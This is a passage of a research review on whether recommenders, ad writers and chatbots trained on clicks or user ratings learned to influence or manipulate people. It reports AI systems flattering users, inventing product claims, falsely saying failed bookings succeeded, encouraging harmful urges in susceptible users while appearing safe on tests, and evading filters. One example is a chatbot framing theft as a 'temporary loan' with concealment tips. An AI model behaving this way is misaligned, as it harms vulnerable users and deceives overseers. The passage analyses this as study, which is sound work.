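*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments. The researchers changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants included a control group and five groups with different rankings, all meant to improve people's feeds. One ranking moved constructive posts up and hostile posts down, and another added news from a range of credible sources.

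On average, the new rankings reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD).

These rankings were designed to steer people, so the study can't show that the platforms' own systems had learned to polarize anybody. But if X had been getting users to spend more time there by making them more hostile, reducing that hostility might have reduced the time they spent, and it went up instead. The new rankings also changed which posts people saw, so the experiment can't separate the effect of less hostility from the effect of different posts.

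### Do small effects add up?

Null results from short experiments don't rule out effects that build up slowly. Even if Liu and colleagues had split all 8,883 viewers into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.02 SD, too large to detect a shift of 0.01 SD from one session. If each shift were permanent, 100 sessions would move a person by 1 SD. But if half of the accumulated shift wore off before each new session, the total would never exceed 0.02 SD.

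So far there is little sign that effects accumulate. If they did, the study that lasted months should have found a much larger change than the one that lasted a week, but it found a change of 1.5 degrees, and the shorter study found 2.1. This comparison is rough, because the two studies changed feeds in different ways and didn't measure exactly the same thing. The longer study also didn't change feeds on people's phones, where most social media use happens.

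Stray and colleagues argue that their experiment probably ran long enough to capture the full effect, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. Three months seems more plausible for usage habits than for political identity. In its summary of the seven-week X study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that people's deeper political identities may take much longer to change than their opinions on current issues.

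Longer experiments would still miss some effects. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may write more of them, and users in both the treatment and control groups will see those posts. Comparing the groups can't detect a change they share. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility about their own audit. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization further if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators would adapt.

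These are good reasons not to treat the null results as final, but they aren't evidence that slow effects exist. Anyone who claims that recommenders have gradually changed what millions of people want still has to show it. The accounts that X users kept following are some early evidence, but only from one platform over seven weeks.

Even proof of a slow effect would not show that a system had learned to cause it. To test that, a company could randomly assign users to a recommender that maximizes the next click or to one that maximizes engagement over several months, then compare what the two groups choose from the same selection of content. None of the field studies above varied how far ahead the system optimized.

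## Have advertising systems learned strategies that nobody chose?

Advertisers pay to influence people, so an ad system that learns to get more clicks is working as intended. But its designers may not have chosen how it gets them or who sees the ads.

### An ad writer trained on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations of their ad text, which they can use, edit or ignore. The first model, released in November 2023, imitated examples of good rewriting. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called AdLlama that learned from clicks.

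The training data came from an older tool, which let advertisers try several texts of their own in the same ad. The team took texts with at least 2,000 views each and paired those that differed only in the body text, which produced about 7 million pairs. In each pair, the text with the higher click rate counted as the better one.

Comparing two texts from the same ad removes many confounders, because the texts share the product, image, title and targeting. Restaurant and real-estate ads, for example, get very different click rates whatever their wording, and a good photo helps any text.

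But the two texts may not have reached the same people. Identical targeting only means the same people were eligible to see both, and the older tool "automatically tests and optimizes" to find the most engaging version. If it showed one text mostly to people who click on many ads, that text could win without being better written. Jiang and colleagues don't say Meta assigned viewers to texts at random.

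Chance also affects which text in a pair gets more clicks. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, the one with the lower rate will get more clicks about 36% of the time.

The team trained a reward model to give each text a score r, so that the predicted chance of text 1 beating text 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. On new pairs, the model picked the winner 57% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to maximize

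E[ r − β KL − α length ]

The KL term keeps the model close to the earlier imitation model, as in the chatbot experiments described above. The team added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long texts. This tendency is a small example of a strategy nobody chose, although it's unclear whether long texts drew more clicks or the reward model overrated them. With more training, the scores kept rising while the texts became irrelevant or repetitive. The team therefore used a second reward model and a few human ratings to choose an intermediate version.

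In early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to use either AdLlama or the imitation model for ten weeks. AdLlama raised click rates by 6.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 13%), from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, though not more ads. The extra variations give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which may account for some of the gain.

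### Product titles at Alibaba

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, describes a similar system for product titles at Alibaba. The platform showed a product's competing titles with equal probability, so the data avoids the main weakness in Meta's.

The team tested a million machine-written titles for 200,000 products and collected 500,000 pairs in which a machine-written title beat the human-written one. To reduce the effect of chance, they ran the same test on a parallel group of users and gave a pair full weight only if the same title won in both groups. In a two-week test on other products, the trained model's titles had a click rate 4.76% higher than the human-written ones, while titles from an untrained model with a simple prompt did 9.83% worse. After full deployment, the gain was 1.11%.

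The Alibaba team also measured revenue per thousand views, which rose by 1.02%, almost the same as the rise in clicks. If advertisers pay by the click, the revenue figure adds little information. The Meta team also counted views, which did not change significantly. Jiang and colleagues say that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Neither paper reports whether more people bought the products, whether buyers were satisfied, or whether the texts were accurate.

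Judging by the published examples, Alibaba's model mostly learned ordinary copywriting, such as putting an attractive feature in brackets at the start of a title. Its instructions forbade inventing details such as prices and endorsements, but its reward depended only on clicks. One of its titles begins "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!", which sounds like a happy customer.

At Meta, advertisers had to approve each text before it ran. That provides some protection against false claims about the product, but advertisers want clicks too. They also see only their own ads, so they couldn't tell from a few suggestions whether the model had learned to exaggerate in general.

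### A job ad that fewer women saw

An ad system also decides who sees each ad. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries with the text "Information about STEM careers". They targeted men and women over 18 equally, but men saw the ad about 2.5 million times and women about 2.0 million times. The gap was widest in the prime career years, and among people aged 35 to 44, men saw the ad 45% more often than women.

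Women clicked on 0.167% of their views and men on 0.131%, so the gap doesn't seem to come from the system learning that women were less likely to click. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap was no larger in countries where fewer women worked or went to school, so the system doesn't seem to have picked up local attitudes either.

Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the gap to price. In Facebook's ad auctions, the suggested bids were higher for women, especially younger ones. Retailers have good reason to pay more to reach women, who make many household purchases. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were also more likely to buy something than men who did.

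The job ad had the same maximum bid for everyone. If that bid wins 50% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women, and there are equal numbers of auctions for each, men will see the ad 25% more often than women. This can happen even if the system has no information about jobs and no rule favoring either sex. Anyone inspecting its code would probably have found only an attempt to keep costs down.

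The researchers found the same pattern on three other ad platforms. They tried to correct it by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected this because US law restricts targeting job ads at one gender.

### Delivery that depends on the picture

That study's evidence on price is indirect, because the researchers didn't vary what they paid. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran identical Facebook ads with budgets from $1 to $50 a day. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ad at the lowest budgets and under 45% at high budgets.

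The researchers then kept the budget and targeting the same and varied the ads' content. An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. Most of this difference came from the image. Adding only a headline or text to an otherwise blank ad had little effect on who saw it, which suggests that the uneven audiences in AdLlama's training pairs may have been a modest problem, at least for gender.

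Facebook's ad auction depends on both the bid and Facebook's estimate of how likely a person is to respond. Suppose it ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. If that chance is 2% for men and 1% for women, an advertiser would have to bid twice as much for women as for men to rank equally with both.

The skew was there from the start, which suggests that these predictions did not come from how people responded to the ad itself. When the researchers swapped the two images after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked.

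The team made pictures that were 98% transparent to check whether software was classifying the images. They looked like blank white squares to people, but the image data was still in the file. Among all US users, the invisible pictures meant to appeal to men reached an audience about 58% male, compared with 44% for those meant to appeal to women. People can't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so the system must have been acting on its own predictions.

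The researchers also ran realistic ads for 11 kinds of jobs. Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's audience, so they uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, with white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, and inferred race from region. These were the most skewed results:

| Job | Audience |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
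| Taxi driver | 75% Black |

All the job ads ran at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. Price therefore can't explain the differences between them. The audiences for housing ads also varied, from 51% to over 72% Black.

The system had probably learned these associations from earlier clicks. More men than women may in fact click on lumber jobs, but if the system shows those jobs mainly to men, it will collect little data on whether women's interest changes.

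In 2019, Facebook settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. This limits what advertisers can choose, but Ali and colleagues got skewed audiences without using any such targeting. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to change how its system delivers ads, so that the audience for a housing ad is closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. It introduced the change in 2023.

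### How people learn to ignore ads

Ads can also change how people respond to later ads. Google's researchers call it *ads blindness* when people become less likely to click on ads, and *ads sightedness* when they become more likely to. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured both.

Suppose version B of a search page shows more ads than version A. People click on more ads right away because there are more of them, but over several months they may learn that the ads aren't worth looking at. An A/B test measures the sum of the two effects. Running the test longer doesn't separate them, because the immediate effect also changes with the season and with other updates to the site, and these changes are often larger than the learned effect.

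One solution is to show both groups the same page after the test. For example, one group sees A and the other sees B for three months, and then both see A. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw during the test.

This gives no result until the test ends, so Google added a second comparison. Each day it showed B to a new random set of users who normally saw A, and compared them with the group that had been seeing B since the test began. Both groups see the same page that day. If the newcomers click on 3.0% of the ads and the long-term group clicks on 2.7%, the long-term group has learned to click 10% less.

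In ten such experiments, the learned change leveled off over time, roughly following

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

with the same k for all ten. If half of the change took 60 days, for example, a 90-day test would capture about 65% of it.

Seeing better ads made people more willing to click on ads, and seeing worse ones made them less willing. The experiments tracked browser cookies instead of people, so users who deleted their cookies dropped out. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, since there is no obvious reason why the resulting error would depend on ad quality.

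In response to these findings, Google adjusted its ad ranking in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after they clicked. Over two years, it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business. A short A/B test might have favored showing more ads.

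Ads blindness is good evidence that an ad system can change people's behavior for months without anyone intending it. But ads blindness reduced the clicks the system was supposed to increase, so the system had not learned to cause it as a way to earn reward. After Google changed its ad ranking, the company had an incentive to influence how people would respond to future ads. People at the company chose that incentive, and satisfying users is a fairly benign way to act on it.

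LinkedIn has studied the same trade-off. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) calls engagement and revenue "critical, yet often conflicting objectives" and describes experiments designed to track how members' behavior changes over time.

### Selling to simulated customers

The most worrying strategy a click-driven ad writer might learn is to make false claims. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested for this with simulated customers. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, and instructed the models to encourage people to buy while staying true to the product description.

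For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers who each chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments on the pitches. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the results for misrepresentation on 1,024 new products:

| Model and training data | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
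|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% gain in sales was accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different rows of their table. The sales gain is from Llama trained on winning pitches alone, whose misleading pitches rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise is from Llama trained on comments as well, and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times. In two of those checks, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training,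 so the whole increase comes from the other check.

Misrepresentation increased in all four rows, and did so again when the researchers repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, income and similar facts. The second experiment had the largest increase in percentage points, from 2.44% to 3.58%. But the link to winning is weak. Qwen had the largest relative increase in the table, 57%, but its sales barely rose. Fine-tuning on any sales pitches, winning or not, may make a model less accurate. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help show whether competition was responsible.

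The researchers ran similar tests with election speeches and social media posts. The clearest result came from Qwen's posts about news articles. After Qwen was trained with comments, its posts won 57.5% of comparisons, and the share containing numbers that weren't in the article rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. One post changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share with unsupported numbers fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. So training for popularity can increase false claims, but doesn't always.

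El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training with comments. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, which is close to the result with simulated customers. Only 38 people made these choices, so they are weaker evidence than 925 independent choices would be. Nobody was spending money, and the researchers don't report whether people preferred the misleading pitches. People may have preferred the trained model's descriptions only because the writing was livelier, with the false claims making no difference.

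Lying to simulated customers is also unusually safe, because they never receive the product and so can't return it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. Some were also unrealistic shoppers, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims. However, most of those penalties come after the click, so they wouldn't affect the reward of a system rewarded only for clicks.

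### Influence or side effect?

The gap in Lambrecht and Tucker's job ad is a side effect of pricing. Other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach women, so software that had learned nothing about how people respond could produce the same gap. The skew that Ali and colleagues found when they changed only the ad's content does seem to come from learning, but the system learned to find people who were likely to click, not how to make people click. The effects can still be serious, since people can't respond to a job ad they never see.

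AdLlama and Alibaba's title writer are the clearest cases of learned influence on people. Both were trained to find wording that gets more clicks, and both did so in live tests. The companies wanted those clicks, but the systems learned the wording in training. There is no evidence so far that either system learned to deceive people, but the published tests would not have detected deception. Meta could check by comparing a sample of AdLlama's texts with the advertisers' originals and counting the claims the model added, then doing the same for the imitation model.

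## Have chatbots trained on user feedback learned to manipulate?

AdLlama learned from clicks on ads. Chatbot companies have comparable data, because users can rate each reply with an emoji or a thumbs-up. A chatbot also has more opportunity to influence people than an ad writer does, since it writes each reply for one person, who may have just described their worst problem.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to write replies that get more hearts.

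The team chose hearts partly because users who left them tended to stay. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are only correlations. Someone who likes the chatbot will probably leave more hearts and come back more often, whatever it writes.

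The team then trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had a heart. The reward model reads a reply and the conversation before it, and predicts the chance p of a heart. Training minimizes

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 otherwise. To check the predictions, the team scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the scores with the change in hearts in each version's A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. That is impressive, but Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. Once training starts searching for high-scoring replies, it also finds the reward model's mistakes.

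Meta then trained three models that differed only in how much hearts counted. Each also earned reward for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three and recorded at least a million prompts for each:

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live heart rate | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
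| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) amounts to about three more hearts per 10,000 replies. The reward model's average score had risen by 18% and 33% for the two trained models, so it overestimated both gains, but chance could explain the differences.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

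The goodbyes came from a confounder, because users often leave a heart as they close a chat, which is also when the chatbot says goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so the reward model gave goodbyes high scores. In one case, a user said hello, and the reward model gave a high score to a reply saying it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, the model with the largest weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn. The two trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

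Goodbyes can't explain much of the 28% gain, though. Even if adding "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, increasing the share of replies that say it from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the tone.

Ending chats early could also have inflated the figure, because Meta counted hearts per prompt. Suppose a user leaves one heart at the end of every chat. If the average chat shrinks from ten prompts to eight, hearts per prompt rise by 25%. Han and colleagues don't report how long the chats lasted.

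Manipulation, as defined at the start, has four conditions: training rewards the steering, the system does it systematically, the person can't readily see it, and it leaves them worse off. Meta's model clearly meets the first two. Users could see that it was cheerful, but not that Meta had tuned the cheerfulness to earn hearts. The evidence of harm is weak. Helpfulness scores fell by 16%, but nobody measured whether users were worse off. The model also kept saying goodbye, which doesn't fit well with the usual worry that such training will keep people talking.

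More worryingly, Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so a pleasant false reply could score as well as a pleasant true one. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals. Only the helpfulness and safety rewards worked against this.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

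OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering reply 2 points above the honest one. The honest reply wins by 0.4 points if the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, but the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points if the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

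Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

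An A/B test removes hidden causes, but this one's results included thumbs-up ratings, which training had also started to reward. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore do well in both training and the test. The test was also a poor guide to how people would feel after weeks of flattery.

It's still unclear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account, from May 2, also lists fresher data and changes to memory among the possible causes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI offers only an "early assessment" that together they made the model more sycophantic. Isolating the effect of the ratings would require training the same update without them and comparing the two models, and neither account reports such a comparison.

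The steering was unintended, since OpenAI wanted better ratings but not flattery. Whether it was manipulation is harder to decide. Many users noticed the flattery within days, which counts against calling it covert, but someone whose impulsive plan the model had just praised may not have. OpenAI lists mental health, emotional reliance and risky behavior as concerns, but gives no figures for actual harm.

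### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Nobody can ethically train a chatbot on vulnerable people to see how badly it will treat them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users instead, in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
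| A user tells a therapy chatbot about an urge to drink, gamble or steal | Support for giving in | To encourage the user |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the failure | To say the booking went through, stall, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | The user goes ahead and has a good time | To leave out the risks |
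| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

A language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Another, usually Llama-3-8B, played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The chatbot was also Llama-3-8B, in a version with ordinary safety training. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot holds 160 conversations in each setting.
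2. The simulated users rate them.
3. The best-rated sixteenth count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies like the first group and less likely to produce replies like the second.

The updated chatbot then holds the next round of conversations. KTO suits this kind of feedback because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply. Other common methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message, which users rarely do.

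Before training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all the conversations, though it sometimes gave harmful advice and already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking about taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called this a "temporary loan" and gave tips for hiding it. Training also made Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, considerably more harmful.

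The researchers had instructed the simulated users to like these replies. The booking tool failed every time, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the third setting unrealistic. Like the simulated recommenders that learned to shift tastes, this chatbot learned through training to find and exploit a weakness the researchers had built in. The result is little evidence of how common that weakness is among real people.

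### Singling out the susceptible 2%

The researchers found that the weakness doesn't have to be common. In a version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful urges, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot also saw notes on each user's character, which suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

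Training on user ratings can reward manipulation even when few users are susceptible to it. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate harmful encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while everyone else rates them 3 and 8. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, good advice earns an average rating of 7.94 and harmful encouragement earns 3.12, so it does best by always giving good advice. If it can tell them apart, it can earn 8.02 by giving harmful encouragement only to the susceptible users. The 0.08-point gain is enough to reward the behavior but too small for anyone watching the average rating to notice.

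The training method may have made rare users more influential. In a batch of 160 conversations, 2% is about three users. If harmful replies to those three get the top ratings, those replies make up almost a third of the ten that count as thumbs-up.

The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even when its notes didn't describe them as gullible. In another test, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the notes differed only in the person's favorite color, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than when the notes described a gullible person. Williams and colleagues think the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. When both groups started with identical messages and notes, the chatbot could tell them apart only from the conversation that followed. It behaved harmfully with 75% of susceptible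 users and 20% of the others.

This case comes closest in this section to meeting the whole definition of manipulation, although the victims were simulated. Training rewarded the behavior, and the chatbot did it systematically. A susceptible user could not see that other people got better advice, and would end up worse off by following the advice they were given.

It is still unclear whether these chatbots intend to manipulate users. In one experiment, a trained chatbot wrote private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and quite often it also showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive. This could be evidence of planning, or just a justification for replies the model had already learned to give, since written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at an answer.

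Williams and colleagues call this behavior feedback *gaming* rather than *tampering*. The chatbot took advantage of what some users already liked to hear, whereas the recommenders in the simulations described earlier changed what users wanted. Williams and colleagues also tried optimizing over conversations of up to ten steps, where slower forms of influence might work. Training became unstable, and the chatbot did no more harm than when trained over one or two steps.

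### Safety training and filters

The researchers tried two common remedies. One was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the chatbot's results on public safety tests, so a company relying on those tests might have concluded the problem was solved.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and filter out harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best.

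In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This is harder to catch because a travel agent might reasonably ask the same question.

The filter detected most of the harmful replies in the therapy and political settings, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline replies that remained. Among replies that pass a filter, training still favors those that please the user most, and in these settings they were probably the ones closest to being harmful.

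Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when every user was susceptible. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the harmful behavior.

Williams and colleagues cite some related evidence from real people. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead its evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. They suggest a connection but have no evidence that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

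### Later experiments with simulated users

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the four settings, all but the bookings one, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, so the study doesn't test the 2% result. For each model, the researchers measured how much more harmfully it treated susceptible users than others.

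Models again targeted susceptible users, but the link between targeting and model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited these users less in therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more in the advice and political settings (+0.81 and +0.72).

To find out why, the researchers made the advice setting gradually more like therapy. Telling the models to act as therapists was enough to remove the link between size and harm. To get close to the pattern in the therapy setting, they also had to remove signs of approval-seeking from what susceptible users wrote. Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but are also better at spotting who wants approval.

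Existing safety training gave some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models with 7 billion parameters did so little or not at all. Different training methods may explain why safety data failed in the earlier study. Eshuijs and colleagues used a method that compares five replies to the same message, so it can reinforce only what a model already writes fairly often. Williams and colleagues used KTO on the extremes from 160 conversations, where one unusual reply could have a large effect.

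The simulated users also rewarded harmless habits. In both the therapy and the advice settings, they gave higher ratings when the chatbot asked a question. But at Meta, training on hearts from real users halved the number of follow-up questions. Simulated feedback can therefore be wrong about even basic preferences, such as whether people like a chatbot to ask questions.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such training also makes a model less honest in general. The researchers simulated about 20,000 therapy conversations and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the higher-rated half. When no users were biased toward bad advice, the model gave deceptive answers to 27.9% of the questions in a separate test. The rate was 30.5% with 10% biased users, 28.8% with 20%, and 36.5% when all users were biased.

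Hu and colleagues emphasize the increase at 10%. But the test seems to have only about 180 questions, so the increase amounts to about five answers and could easily be chance. The result with only biased users is more convincing, though few companies will have a user base like that.

### Where does sycophancy come from?

All these experiments suggest that training on people's approval teaches models to please them. Three studies from October and November 2026 challenge this as a general explanation of sycophancy.

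Companies usually start with a base model and use *instruction tuning* to teach it to imitate examples of good replies. Then, in *preference training*, the model learns from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, because people often prefer replies that agree with them.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models whose developers had published a version from every stage. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic before and after preference training:

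| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates the user when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

In every case, the instruction-tuned model scored at least 92% as high before preference training as it did after. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

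The 92% figure somewhat overstates the case, because a model that ignored the user's views would still agree half the time in the opinion test. Measured from that 50% baseline, Tülu 3 had 83% of its eventual sycophancy before preference training. But its increase during preference training was the largest in the table, so the main result still holds.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training text activated an internal pattern they had linked to sycophancy. In all three model families, the preferred replies activated it more than the rejected ones, so preference training does push models toward sycophancy. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in instruction tuning as in preference training, and the datasets that activated the pattern most came from instruction tuning.

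Human approval may still have had an indirect influence. Much of the instruction-tuning data came from leading companies' chatbots, which had already been through preference training. An open model could therefore pick up sycophancy by imitating a chatbot that had learned it from people's ratings. Yang and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been using one word for two behaviors. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 model versions from five families.

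One behavior is deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B." Every base model already did this, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training changed how much the models deferred, but hardly changed which sources they deferred to most.

The other behavior is giving up an answer when the user objects. Base models mostly kept their answers when told only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every later version gave in more often. The finished models still abandoned between 6% and 52% of the answers they had held most firmly. Most of this behavior appeared with instruction tuning, and preference training reduced it in Tülu 3.

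Yang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their test, base models abandoned correct answers more often than instruction-tuned ones did. But the challenges in that test escalate from a simple objection to arguments and citations, and the models answer in free text. Base models may tend to ignore a bare objection but give in to an argument. In both studies, Tülu 3 gave in less after preference training than before it.

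*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded how agreeable replies were in three datasets of human preferences. In all three, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 points in votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in a dataset with annotators from five countries.

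Much of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. But when Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that the graders considered invalid, the difference was 23.4 points, compared with 14.2 for valid factual claims. In the five-country dataset, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such invalid claims.

The study also found two ways for a model to become more agreeable without any new human feedback. The researchers trained versions of a small model using another model as a judge, which they told to reward values such as supportiveness or social harmony. These versions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those whose judges rewarded the opposite values. The researchers had picked values they expected to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

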